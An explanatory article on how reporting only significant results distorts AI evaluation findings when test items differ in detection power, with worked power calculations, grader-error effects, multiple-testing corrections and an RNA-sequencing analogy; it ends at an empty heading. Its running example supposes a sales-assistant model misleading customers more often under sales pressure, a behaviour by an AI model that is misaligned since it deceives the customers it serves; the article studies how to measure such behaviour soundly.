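# Reporting only significant results when test items differ in detection power: the bias in AI evaluation and its corrections

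## What is significance-filtered reporting, and why do test items differ in detection power?

Significance-filtered reporting means testing many things separately and then reporting, or reasoning from, only the statistically significant results. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, connect this "significance filter" with the statistician Ronald Fisher's 1926 advice to ignore every result that misses the 5 per cent level. Much of medicine seems to have followed that advice, since non-significant results were strikingly scarce when van Zwet and Cator plotted more than a million test statistics from medical papers published from 1976 to 2019.

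The habit carries over easily to AI. An evaluation of a language model gives the model a set of test cases and records how it behaves on each. Each test case is called an item, and it can be a question, a prompt, a scenario or a task for an agent. An evaluation suite is a set of items whose results are summarised to describe the model's behaviour. Researchers often want to know whether a change, such as an edited prompt or a new model version, altered the behaviour, and on which items. If they test each item separately and publish only the items with significant results, their list depends both on where the behaviour changed and on where the test could detect a change. Items differ a good deal in how easily a test can detect a change.

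### One sentence added to a prompt

Suppose a researcher has 60 test items, each a scenario in which a sales assistant built on a language model could mislead a customer. She wants to know whether the model misleads customers more often when she adds a sentence to the prompt saying that the company is about to miss its monthly target. The model's output varies from run to run, so she runs each item 30 times without the sentence and 30 times with it. Running a model many times on the same input to estimate how often a behaviour occurs is called resampling. An item's base rate is how often the model misleads the customer without the added sentence.

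In one scenario the model misleads the customer in 12 of 30 runs without the sentence and in 18 of 30 with it, a rise from 40% to 60%. Another 60 runs would give somewhat different counts even if nothing about the model had changed. The standard error is the typical size of that chance error. For a difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with $n$ independent runs per condition, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

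which comes to 12.6 percentage points here. A simple significance test divides the observed difference by its standard error and compares the result with 1.96, a threshold that chance alone crosses about 5% of the time when the sentence has no effect. Twenty points divided by 12.6 is 1.58, so this scenario fails the test. Had it passed, it would be a flagged item.

Now assume that the true rates really are 40% and 60%. How often would the test come out significant? That probability is the detection power, and for a true difference $d$ the normal approximation gives

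$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{|d|}{SE}-1.96\right)+\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|d|}{SE}-1.96\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The answer is 35%. The researcher would miss a real 20-point rise about two times in three.

The usual target for power is 80%. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) approximates the number of runs this requires per condition as $n \approx 2(1.96+0.84)^2\mu(1-\mu)/\delta^2$, where $\mu$ is the approximate rate in both conditions and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. The sales scenario requires 98 runs per condition, and a 5-point difference near 50% requires about 1,600. The calculation can also be reversed to find the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that a test would detect with a given power. With 30 runs per condition and rates around 50%, it is about 34 points.

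A non-significant result therefore often means very little. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models trained on their own outputs, a probe of 10 harmful requests showed the model's refusal rate falling by 10 points over training. The fall disappeared with 50 requests, but this larger probe had a minimum detectable effect of about 11 points, so the study draws no conclusion about whether training eroded safety.

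These figures look poor compared with the usual guidance for evaluations because most of that guidance concerns the suite's average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that about 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference between two models' mean scores. In another of his examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect on the mean from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Adding questions increases power for the mean but not for any single question, so a suite can have respectable power for its average and almost none for most of its items. At ten runs per condition, for example, a single item with rates around 50% has a minimum detectable effect of roughly 53 points.

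### Two things called sensitivity

People call an item "sensitive" in two senses, and confusing them causes serious problems here. They may mean that changing the prompt has a large true effect on the model's behaviour, or that any effect is easy to detect. A scenario where the added sentence raises deception by 30 points is sensitive in the first sense, even if the researcher ran it five times and saw no change. A scenario with a true rise of 4 points is sensitive in the second sense if it is run ten thousand times, because the result will be significant nearly every time.

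Power mixes the two, since the true effect is one of its inputs. To compare items on detectability alone, one has to fix an effect and ask how likely the test would be to find that same effect on each item. The choice of what counts as "the same effect" can reverse the ranking of items.

### Runs and base rates

The most obvious cause of unequal power is the number of runs. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that many safety evaluations sample a single output per input, while others sample hundreds. One run per condition allows no item-level test, and it can be unrepresentative of how the model usually responds to the item. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority verdict of 20 runs on only 92.5% of safety prompts. Run counts can also differ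 within one suite, for instance where agent tasks are long and expensive.

Base rate works through the term $p(1-p)$ in the standard error. It peaks at 0.25 when the behaviour occurs half the time and drops to about 0.02 at a rate of 2%. A rare behaviour is a quiet background, and a jump stands out against it. The table gives the approximate power at 30 runs per condition for two versions of "the same effect": a rise of 20 percentage points, and a multiplication of the odds by 2.25, which is an equal shift in log-odds on every item. (The odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are their logarithm.)

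| Base rate | Rate after +20 points | Power | Rate after odds × 2.25 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22% | 71% | 4.4% | 8% |
| 10% | 30% | 52% | 20% | 19% |
| 40% | 60% | 35% | 60% | 35% |
| 75% | 95% | 62% | 87% | 23% |

When every item's rate rises by 20 percentage points, the change is easiest to detect on the 2% item and hardest on the 40% item. When every item instead rises by the same amount in log-odds, a 2.25-fold rise in odds, the change is easier to detect on the 40% item than on the 2% item. The 40% row is identical in both halves of the table because a 20-point rise from 40% is exactly a 2.25-fold rise in odds. At 2%, the same multiplication adds only 2.4 points, which can hardly ever be detected with 30 runs.

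The normal approximation is poor in the 2% row, where the researcher expects 0.6 occurrences in 30 runs. Fisher's exact test, which avoids the approximation, has a power of about 50% for the rise from 2% to 22%, rather than 71%, and about 25% for the rise from 40% to 60%. The 20-point rise is still easier to detect from the lower starting rate.

The right scale can't be determined from the statistics alone, because it depends on how the added sentence acts on the model, which is usually what the researcher is trying to find out. Change can also be measured proportionally, and on that scale too, rare behaviours are hard to test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) simulated the power of eight safety suites to detect a halving of a model's harm rate. At a harm rate of 1%, power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. At 8%,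 half of the suites had adequate power. Whether rare behaviours are easy to test therefore depends on the unit of change, and anyone who says they are should name the unit.

The base rate explains only part of the difference in noise between real items. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the score on each item varied across eight training runs of one small model that differed only in their random seed. Median noise was 0.261 on items from HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, and 0.071 on items from MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. The model's median success rate $p$ was 51% on HellaSwag and 16% on MMLU, which makes $p(1-p)$ larger on HellaSwag. Dividing out the base rate leaves 0.615 against 0.198, so the ratio falls only modestly, from 3.7 to 3.1. The paper attributes the remaining gap to HellaSwag's wrong answers,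 which were designed to be nearly as plausible as the right ones, so that small differences in training flip the model's choice.

That excess comes from retraining. When one fixed model answers the same prompt in independent runs, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends only on the base rate, so using a single standard error for all items is a mistake. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared model versions on 2,000 exam questions with ten runs each and applied one standard error per pair of models. For Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the standard error was 0.085, so any change above 0.167 counted as "reliable". On an item with a true rate of 50% in both versions, two sets of ten runs differ by more than that about half the time. Cacioli's own check supports this. Shuffling the version labels produced 229 "reliable" improvements at the 95th percentile, compared with 321 in the real data.

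### Floors and ceilings

An item is at the floor if the model never shows the behaviour and at the ceiling if it always does. Power on items at or near these limits depends heavily on the direction of the effect, because a rate of zero cannot fall and a rate of 95% can rise by at most 5 points.

Questions that both versions of a model always get right, or both always get wrong, are common. Cacioli had to set aside 52% of the questions for the Llama pair and 67% for a Qwen pair for this reason. Those models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, but stronger models show the same problem. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, screened eleven benchmarks on three models from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, counting the items on which at least one model scored between 10% and 90%. Such items made up only 7% to 27% of the widely used GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and IFEval. For code evaluation, *How Much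 Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95, meaning that 59% to 95% of the variation in scores lies between items and the rest between repeated runs of the same item. With pass-or-fail scores, the upper end of that range implies that most items nearly always pass or nearly always fail.

Zero occurrences in ten runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 26%, so the true rate of an apparent floor item may have changed quite a bit without anyone noticing.

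### Errors by the grader

A grader, which in current practice is often another language model, decides whether each run shows the behaviour. If the grader catches a share $t$ of true cases and wrongly reports a share $f$ of the others, a true rate $\theta$ becomes a measured rate of $f + (t-f)\theta$. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same relation in terms from medical testing. Every difference between true rates shrinks by the factor $t-f$, which statisticians call Youden's J.

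*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the bias with a grader that misses 10% of true cases and raises a false alarm on 30% of the others. With that grader, a rise from 40% to 60% looks like a rise from 54% to 66%, and power at 30 runs falls from 35% to 16%. Power falls much more at a low base rate. A rise from 2% to 22% looks like one from 31% to 43%, and power drops from 71% to 16%. The rare behaviour was easier to test because its baseline rate was low, and the false alarms raise that rate enough to remove the whole advantage.

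The shrinkage can also differ across items. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) allows each piece of content its own miss rate and false-alarm rate, and notes that averages from a convenient validation sample mislead when the risky content is also the hard content to label. Results also vary with the wording of the grader's instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the measured harmful-response rate of the model DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across twelve wordings. It is possible to estimate the error rates and undo the shrinkage, but according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when $t-f$ is small.

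### Discrimination, and what safety benchmarks look like

Psychometrics, the theory of psychological and educational tests, has its own name for items that separate test-takers well. In the two-parameter model of item response theory, the probability that model $m$ responds safely to item $j$ is

$$P = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m - b_j)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\theta_m$ the model's underlying safety, $b_j$ the item's difficulty and $a_j$ its discrimination. An improvement of $\Delta\theta$ in the model shifts the item's log-odds by $a_j\Delta\theta$. Take two items that both start at a 40% rate of safe responses, and a new version with $\Delta\theta = 0.5$. With a discrimination of 2, the rate rises to 64%, and 30 runs per version detect the rise half the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, it rises to 46% and the power is 8%.

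That difference can be one of true change or of detectability, depending on what the evaluator wants to measure. For someone who cares about these particular scenarios, the first item did change more. For someone using the items to measure one underlying trait, both versions of the question probe the same improvement, and the first detects it better.

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted this model to six safety benchmarks, with between 29 and 82 language models on each. They measured the spread of discrimination by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was lowest for SimpleSafety, a suite of 100 items, at 0.46, followed by HarmBench at 0.61 and Anthropic's red-team prompts at 0.69. It ranged from 0.92 to 0.97 for AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench and the biology part of WMDP,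 which tests knowledge relevant to bioweapons. On those three, most items separate models weakly and a few separate them sharply. There were ceiling effects here too, with 67 of 77 models scoring above 95% on the Anthropic prompts.

This is good evidence that safety items are far from interchangeable. However, as Spagliardi and colleagues point out, the parameters depend on the set of models tested and are not fixed properties of the items. They also describe differences between models, so an item that sharply separates Llama from Claude may be only weakly sensitive to one added sentence in a prompt. An item's discrimination therefore can't be taken directly as its power in a prompt experiment.

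### The forms the filter takes

In the crudest form of significance-filtered reporting, the researcher with the sales scenarios lists the nine where the added sentence "had an effect" and leaves out the other 51. Readers cannot tell whether the sentence did nothing in those 51 or the test was too weak to detect an effect. Xu and Wu avoid this by separating items that are "practically equivalent" between two models from items that are "inconclusive". Even with 50 runs per item and benchmarks chosen for having enough mid-range items, between 7.6% and 24.7% of items stayed inconclusive. If a paper had published only the flagged items, readers would not have known which of the rest were equivalent and which were inconclusive.

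Putting stars beside the significant rows of a table is a milder form of filtering. The table still includes every estimate, so a patient reader can work with them all, but the discussion tends to cover only the starred rows. The estimates in those rows are too high on average, more so where power is low.

A count such as "the sentence changed behaviour in 21 of 60 scenarios" depends on the number of runs as well as on the model. If the true rate rose from 40% to 60% in all 60 scenarios, the expected number of significant results would be 21 with 30 runs per condition and 49 with 98.

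Case studies are the easiest form of significance-filtered reporting to overlook because they need not include a p-value. The researcher picks a few flagged scenarios, reads the model transcripts (records of individual runs, including prompts, reasoning, messages and tool calls) and explains why the sentence made the model deceive. Because she chose the scenarios by significance, if those with a low base rate and a clear-cut grading rule were the easiest to flag, her explanation will be based mostly on such scenarios, however well she reads the transcripts.

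## How does the filter distort conclusions when power is unequal?

In the scenario where the added sentence really does raise the rate of misleading answers from 40% to 60%, the true rise is 20 points. With 30 runs per condition, the standard error is 12.6 points, so an estimate has to reach about 24.8 points to pass the test. An accurate estimate would fail, so any estimate that puts this scenario on the researcher's list is too high.

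### How large a flagged estimate is on average

Assume that the estimate follows a normal distribution around the true effect $d$, so that it equals $d + SE \cdot Z$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. It passes the test in the positive direction when $Z$ is greater than $c = 1.96 - d/SE$. The average of all standard normal values above $c$ is $\varphi(c)/(1-\Phi(c))$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. (The derivative of $\varphi(z)$ is $-z\varphi(z)$, so integrating $z\varphi(z)$ from $c$ upwards gives $\varphi(c)$, and dividing by the probability of landing above $c$ gives the average.) The mean of a positive significant estimate is therefore

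$$d + SE \cdot \frac{\varphi(c)}{1-\Phi(c)}, \qquad c = 1.96 - \frac{d}{SE}$$

In the sales scenario, $d/SE$ is 1.58 and $c$ is 0.38, so the second term is 13.3 points. A true rise of 20 points is therefore estimated at 33 points on average when it is significant enough to be reported.

Some significant estimates have the wrong sign, which statisticians call a sign error, or type S error. The share of significant results with this error is $\Phi(-1.96-d/SE)$ divided by the power. The exaggeration ratio, or type M error, is the average absolute value of significant estimates divided by the true effect. Gelman and Carlin (2014) proposed in *Beyond Power Calculations* that researchers calculate both quantities alongside power, and the free R package *retrodesign*, available on CRAN, calculates them.

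Van Zwet and Cator prove that the exaggeration ratio depends on the true effect and the standard error only through $d/SE$, and that it falls as power rises. One table can therefore show the distortion for all items. Its last column concerns the usual 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| True effect ÷ standard error | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Sign errors among flagged results | Flagged intervals containing the true effect |
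|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 | under 0.01% | 97% |
| 2.0 | 52% | 1.4 | under 0.01% | 95% |
| 1.58 (sales scenario) | 35% | 1.7 | 0.06% | 93% |
| 1.0 | 17% | 2.5 | 0.9% | 84% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 3.1 | 2.3% | 78% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 9.5 | 24% | 32% |

Gelman and Carlin say that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and sign errors when it falls below about 10%. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) imagine two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. With 100 raters, more than 80% of samples give a significant result, and those results overstate the preference slightly. With 25 raters, power is about 30%, and the smallest majority that is significant under an exact test is 18 of 25, or 72%, which is 7 points above the true preference.

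The bottom row of the table comes from a published study, which reported that women's voting preferences before the 2012 US election differed by 17 points between phases of the menstrual cycle. Its p-value of 0.035 implies a standard error of 8.1 points. Barack Obama's support in the polls had moved by only 7 points during the entire campaign, so Gelman and Carlin took 2 points as the upper end of what was plausible. If the true effect was 2 points, the study had a power of 6%, and an estimate had to be at least about 16 points, eight times the true effect, to be significant. A significant estimate had a 24% chance of pointing the wrong way, and its size was on average 9.7 times the true effect in a simulation (9.5 times by the exact normal calculation).

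These calculations require an assumption about the true effect, and the results can be very sensitive to it. Gelman and Carlin's other example is a survey that found attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters, with a standard error of 3.3 points. A significant estimate would be 8 times too large on average if the true difference were 1 point, and 77 times too large if it were 0.1 points. They insist on taking the assumed effect from outside the data, because using the significant estimate itself would make the study seem to have plenty of power.

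### Confidence intervals and expected replication

A 95% confidence interval contains the true effect in 95% of experiments, whether or not the result is significant, but this guarantee does not hold for the significant results alone. Van Zwet and Cator prove that when power is 50% or less, fewer than 95% of the intervals from significant results contain the true effect. So readers can't avoid the filter's distortion by looking at intervals instead of p-values.

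Whether a significant result indicates decent power depends on which effects are common. Van Zwet and Cator show that if small ratios of effect to standard error are more common than large ones, the confidence intervals of significant results contain the true effect too rarely on average. They also collected 732 test statistics from 51 medical articles, taken from a screening step before any selection, and the distribution fits that condition. An evaluation suite in which most items barely respond to a prompt edit would fit it too.

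Inflated estimates also make people too confident that a result will repeat. In *The statistical significance filter leads to overconfident expectations of replicability*, Vasishth and Gelman (2017) consider an experiment with a true power of 15%. If a researcher sees only significant results and calculates power from the reported effects, the answer is never below 50%, because an estimate exactly on the threshold implies 50%. They also examined ten reading experiments from psycholinguistics, where power calculated from each experiment alone ranged from 17% to 60%. These figures could be as much as 12 times too high compared with the power implied by a meta-analysis of all ten. Researchers who never calculate power can make the same mistake, because a series of significant results looks dependable.

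Lakens and Gelman disagree about whether sign and magnitude errors are good concepts. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, calls the sign error conceptually incoherent and argues that its probabilities merely reproduce the false-positive rate of a directional test, or the false discovery rate. For exaggeration, he would rather teach the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that could have been significant. Gelman replied below the post that the two errors describe what happens when people select on significance, and that he recommends them widely although he rarely selects that way himself. Neither doubts that selection inflates estimates. For an evaluation suite, the critical effect size (24.8 points in the sales scenario) is easier to use because it can be calculated without guessing the true effect, but it doesn't show how far the flagged estimates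 overshoot.

### One suite, two kinds of item

If every item had the same power and the same true effect, the filter would exaggerate that effect by the same factor on each item. When power is unequal, the factor varies between items, so differences in noise look like differences in behaviour.

Suppose the researcher's suite grows to 200 items. Half are short sales chats, and she can run each about 200 times per condition. The other half are long agent tasks, in which the model deals with a customer over many steps, and she can run each about 32 times per condition. With base rates near 50%, the standard error is 5 points on the chats (the precise items) and 12.5 points on the agent tasks (the noisy items). The added sentence raises deception by exactly 10 points on every item.

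| | 100 precise items | 100 noisy items |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 10 points | 10 points |
| Standard error | 5 points | 12.5 points |
| Smallest positive estimate that passes | 9.8 points | 24.5 points |
| Expected number flagged | 52 | 13 |
| Average positive flagged estimate | 13.9 points | 30.7 points |

She publishes the flagged items, and their pattern comes entirely from running the agent tasks 32 times and the other group 200 times. A careful reader will conclude from it that the sentence rarely affects agent tasks, but affects them strongly when it does. He may even explain this by supposing that most agent tasks give the model little occasion to lie, while a few put it under real pressure.

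The low run count can make the noisy results look more impressive, because readers may wrongly assume that an effect detected in only 32 runs must be large. Loken and Gelman called this the "what does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger" fallacy. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues, 2019) discusses the fallacy with a worked example that closely matches one noisy item. The example compares two groups of 33 people and has a power of 13%, an exaggeration ratio of 3.11 and a sign error rate of 2%.

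Suppose she repeats the experiment with the same number of runs. If she took the average flagged estimates at face value, she would expect 79% of the flagged precise items and 69% of the flagged noisy items to be significant again. The true figures are 52% and 13%. She can expect only one or two of her 13 flagged agent tasks to be significant again, and she may then make a second false finding about agent tasks by concluding that they are erratic.

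### Four conclusions that go wrong

The filter distorts the average effect. The 64 or so flagged estimates average about 17 points, while counting every unflagged item as zero gives 5.4. The plain average of all 200 estimates, which the researcher had, matches the true value of 10 points, with a standard error of only 0.7.

The error is larger when we count affected items from the list. The sentence affects every item in the suite, but the list includes only 32% of them (52% of the chats and 13% of the agent tasks).

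Comparing categories by their flagged results is misleading whether the reader uses counts or average sizes. By count, the chats appear four times as susceptible as the agent tasks, but by average size, the agent tasks appear to react more than twice as strongly as the chats. The sizes are more misleading because on noisy items they hardly depend on the true effect. If the sentence had no effect on the agent tasks, the positive flagged estimates there would still average 29 points, compared with 31 for a true effect of 10 points and 33 for a true effect of 20. These averages come almost entirely from the significance threshold and noise. Over the same three true effects, the count rises from about 2.5 positive flags per 100 items to 12 and then 36, so a reader who knows the standard errors could learn something from it, but readers of the flagged list usually don't know them.

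Criminology may offer a field-wide example. Reviews of experiments in criminal justice found that large studies seemed to have no more power than small ones, and that reported effects shrank as samples grew. According to Gelman, Skardhamar and Aaltonen (2017), in *Type M error might explain Weisburd's Paradox*, the filter could produce both patterns, since a small study needs a bigger estimate to reach significance. This explanation is uncertain. In one of the reviews, 68% of the studies were not significant, which doesn't look much like a filtered literature, although Gelman and colleagues found at least one significant result in 42 of the 63 papers they could obtain. Several of the small studies with large effects also tested drug treatments, which may work better than other programmes. Genomics researchers had a related problem with the length of RNA transcripts, which they could check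 using the raw data.

Measures within a single study can differ in the same way. *False Positives and Other Statistical Errors in Standard Analyses of Eye Movements* (2015), a simulation study of reading research, found small magnitude errors for how long readers first fixate on a word, the measure with the highest power, and relatively large ones for "go-past" time, which had low power. Cutting the numbers of subjects and items roughly doubled the errors.

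The last of the four conclusions, that the other 136 items show no effect, is false, because all of them have the full 10-point effect in this suite. Even their estimates, which the filter has biased downwards, average almost 7 points. Tanboga (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, calls equating a non-significant result with "no effect" the most dangerous error in reading clinical trials, and cites a count in which more than half of non-significant trials made such a claim in the abstract. He recommends comparing the confidence interval with the smallest effect that would matter. He calls a result neutral if the whole interval lies between meaningful benefit and meaningful harm, negative if the interval rules out a meaningful benefit but not a meaningful harm, and inconclusive if the interval is wide and still includes a meaningful effect.

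By that standard the researcher can't declare any item unaffected. Suppose a change of 5 points would matter to her. An agent task with an estimate of 8 points has an interval from about −17 to 33, and a chat with an estimate of 3 points has one from about −7 to 13. Even if an item's estimate were exactly zero, she would need about 770 runs per condition for the interval to fit within 5 points on either side.

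Sign errors are a minor problem here, but they can attract a lot of attention. The list has about a one-in-four chance of including at least one agent task on which the sentence appears to *reduce* deception, typically by about 28 points, and people tend to pick such tasks for case studies.

### If the true effects differ

A filtered list is at its worst when every item in the suite has the same true effect, because there are no real differences for the filter to pick out. In practice, true effects will differ between items, and some items will be flagged because the sentence has a larger effect on them.

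Suppose the true effects still average 10 points but vary between items, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. On the precise items, the positive flagged estimates then average 19 points and the true effects behind them average 17. On the noisy items, the estimates average 33 points and the true effects 19. The filter now does select items with above-average true effects, and it exaggerates the effects on the precise items only slightly. The comparison between the groups is still badly wrong, because the estimates differ by 14 points while the true effects differ by only 2. It is therefore useful to know how much the true effects vary between a suite's items before deciding how far to distrust its flagged list.

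### Stricter thresholds and multiple-testing corrections

With 200 tests, many researchers would use a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.66 standard errors. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged items. With that limit set at 5%, the threshold in this suite would be about 2.7 standard errors.

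| Method | Precise items flagged | Their average positive estimate | Noisy items flagged | Their average positive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 52 | 13.9 points | 13 | 31 points |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 24 | 16.5 points | 3 | 39 points |
| Bonferroni | 5 | 20.4 points | 0.2 | 49 points |

The corrections reduce false positives, as intended. If the sentence had no effect on any item, the uncorrected test would flag about 10 of the 200 items, while Bonferroni would flag any items in only about one suite in twenty. Sign errors also become rarer, falling from 2.3% to 0.2% of flagged results on the noisy items.

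In this suite, though, the sentence affects every item, so there are no false positives to prevent. A stricter threshold leaves only larger estimates, and van Zwet and Cator prove in general that the bias grows with the threshold. It also makes the comparison between groups worse. Precise items outnumber noisy ones on the list by 4 to 1 without correction, by about 9 to 1 with Benjamini–Hochberg and by more than 20 to 1 with Bonferroni. If the researcher selects items with Bonferroni but still reports ordinary 95% intervals, about half of the intervals for flagged precise items miss the true effect, as do all of those for flagged noisy items. Widening the intervals to match the threshold fixes most of this problem, but the estimates at their centers stay just as inflated.

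Procedures that control the rates of false positives and false negatives do not control exaggeration, which is a different kind of error. In a simulated example from *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019), the most extreme significant estimate exaggerates the effect by 550%. Under the classical theory of testing, this result is not an error, because the effect exists and the test detected it. Van Zwet and Cator accordingly warn that the proposal to lower the general significance level, which its supporters hope will improve reproducibility, may backfire.

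Banning p-values wouldn't prevent inflated estimates either. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), an overview of statistics for online experiments, attributes the inflation to selecting estimates that exceed a threshold, which favours experiments where noise pushed the estimate up. It adds that Bayesian experiments designed to stop once the evidence is strong enough also give inflated estimates when they stop early, and that the inflation is greater at low power. Adding runs to a test item until the result looks clear can introduce the same bias.

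Ranking can also distort conclusions, even without a threshold. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied leaderboards of language models, where the top place tends to go to a model that was both good and lucky. They estimate that the leading score was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points across 14 benchmarks. When they ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half, the leader's score was off by 2.38 points on average, so the evidence for the effect does not come only from their statistical model. An evaluator who reports "the ten scenarios with the largest change" is ranking items in the same way, and if the items differ in noise, the noisy ones will be overrepresented at the top of the list.

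### When the filter does little harm

If every item has high power, a flagged list describes the suite fairly well. Gelman and Carlin put the exaggeration at a factor of 1.12 when power is 80%, and Vasishth and Gelman consider the problem negligible at or above about that level. To reach 80% power for a 10-point effect, the researcher needs 392 runs per condition on every item, or about 157,000 runs in total, compared with the 46,000 she has now. She could then expect 80 flags in each group, with positive estimates averaging about 11 points in both. The list would still miss 40 items, so claiming "no effect on the rest" would still be false.

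Power has to be high for the items' true effects, which nobody knows beforehand. With the same 392 runs, an item with a true effect of 4 points gets flagged about one time in five, and its positive flagged estimates average 9 points. So in a suite with many weakly affected items, some exaggeration remains at any budget she can afford.

The filter is also harmless when she uses the list only to decide what to examine next. Gelman and colleagues say researchers come to see a cheap, low-power study as a gamble worth taking, and warn that the apparent win is misleading. The gamble is reasonable for choosing leads, provided she reruns the flagged items and takes effect sizes only from the new runs. In the 200-item suite, those effect sizes would average 10 points in both groups, the correct value. The selection would still be lopsided, with 52 chats and 13 agent tasks, so if she also wants to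 understand agent tasks, she should decide how many items to take from each group before she looks at the significance tests.

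## What did RNA sequencing show about unequal detection power?

Genomics researchers found the same problem as in the 200-item suite in real data, where detection power varied with the length of a molecule instead of the number of runs. When a cell uses a gene, it copies the gene into RNA molecules called transcripts, and the number of copies indicates how active the gene is. RNA sequencing estimates that number for thousands of genes at once. In the usual method, a laboratory breaks the RNA into short fragments, a machine reads a large random sample of them, and software counts how many came from each gene. Longer transcripts break into more fragments, so a gene with longer transcripts gets a higher count than one with the same number of shorter transcripts. Researchers then test each gene for a difference between two conditions, such as treated and untreated cells, and list the significant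 genes as "differentially expressed". Each gene corresponds to a test item, and the listed genes correspond to the flagged items.

### Why longer RNA transcripts are easier to flag

Oshlack and Wakefield (2009), in *Transcript length bias in RNA-seq data confounds systems biology*, derive the bias in a few lines. They assume that a gene's fragment count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent random events, in which the variance equals the mean. If a sample has $N$ copies of an RNA transcript of length $L$, the expected count is $cNL$, where $c$ depends on the amount of sequencing. For two samples with $N_1$ and $N_2$ copies, the expected difference divided by its standard error is

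$$\frac{cL(N_1-N_2)}{\sqrt{cL(N_1+N_2)}}=\sqrt{cL}\;\frac{N_1-N_2}{\sqrt{N_1+N_2}}$$

so it grows with the square root of length.

Suppose a treatment raises the activity of two genes by 50%. The short gene goes from 10 expected fragments to 15. The difference is 5 and the standard error is $\sqrt{25}=5$, so their ratio is 1 and the power is 17%. The long gene, whose RNA transcript is four times as long, goes from 40 fragments to 60. The difference is 20 and the standard error is 10, so the ratio is 2 and the power is 52%. The long gene is three times as likely to end up on the list for the same biological change.

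Dividing each count by gene length makes the abundance estimates comparable but does not equalize detection power. Per unit of length, both genes now go from 10 to 15. The standard error of the difference is still 5 for the short gene, but for the long one it is 10 divided by 4, or 2.5, so the ratios of difference to standard error are still 1 and 2. Division removes length from the mean but not from the variance, which becomes $cN/L$.

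James Bullard, who reviewed Oshlack and Wakefield's paper, asked whether they could divide the test statistic itself by $\sqrt{L}$. They thought this would be wrong because the ratio of an estimate to its standard error has a specific meaning, which the division would destroy. Bullard, Purdom and colleagues (2010) tried the division in *Evaluation of statistical methods for normalization and differential expression in mRNA-Seq experiments*. The ranking of genes no longer depended on length, but under a single threshold both power and the false-positive rate now fell as length increased.

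### Three datasets, and microarrays for comparison

To see whether the bias appears in practice, Oshlack and Wakefield reanalysed three published datasets. One compared a human embryonic kidney cell line with a B cell line, another compared mouse embryonic stem cells with the embryoid bodies they develop into, and the third compared human liver with human kidney. The original studies used two makes of sequencing machine and three significance tests. Oshlack and Wakefield sorted the genes by length into bins with equal numbers of genes and calculated the percentage of significant genes in each bin. The percentage rose with gene length in all three datasets, and the trend held when they changed the significance cutoff. As the algebra predicts, the trend appeared even in the stem cell study, which had already divided its counts by gene length.

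Two of the three datasets also had microarray measurements, and neither set of measurements showed this trend. Microarrays, an older technology, measure how much RNA binds to short probes for each gene, so their signal doesn't depend on the length of the RNA transcript. These results help to rule out the possibility that the trend arose because long genes really do change more.

Bullard and colleagues found more direct evidence in a comparison of human brain RNA with a reference sample. They repeated the analysis using 250 randomly selected bases from each gene, and the association between length and significance disappeared. The genes and their true changes were the same as before, so the extra length had caused the association. This method discarded most of the data. Mi, Di and colleagues (2012), in *Length Bias Correction in Gene Ontology Enrichment Analysis Using Logistic Regression*,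 still say that any length correction rests on the fundamental assumption that long genes have no biological reason to change more on average. They consider this assumption statistically unverifiable and rely on the microarray evidence to support it.

The direction of the bias depends on how researchers choose the genes. *Gene ontology analysis for RNA-seq* (Young, Wakefield and colleagues, 2010) found the usual trend in a prostate cancer cell line when genes were flagged by significance, with longer RNA transcripts flagged more often. A cutoff on the size of the estimated change could favor short transcripts instead, because their estimates are noisier.

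### Does deeper sequencing help?

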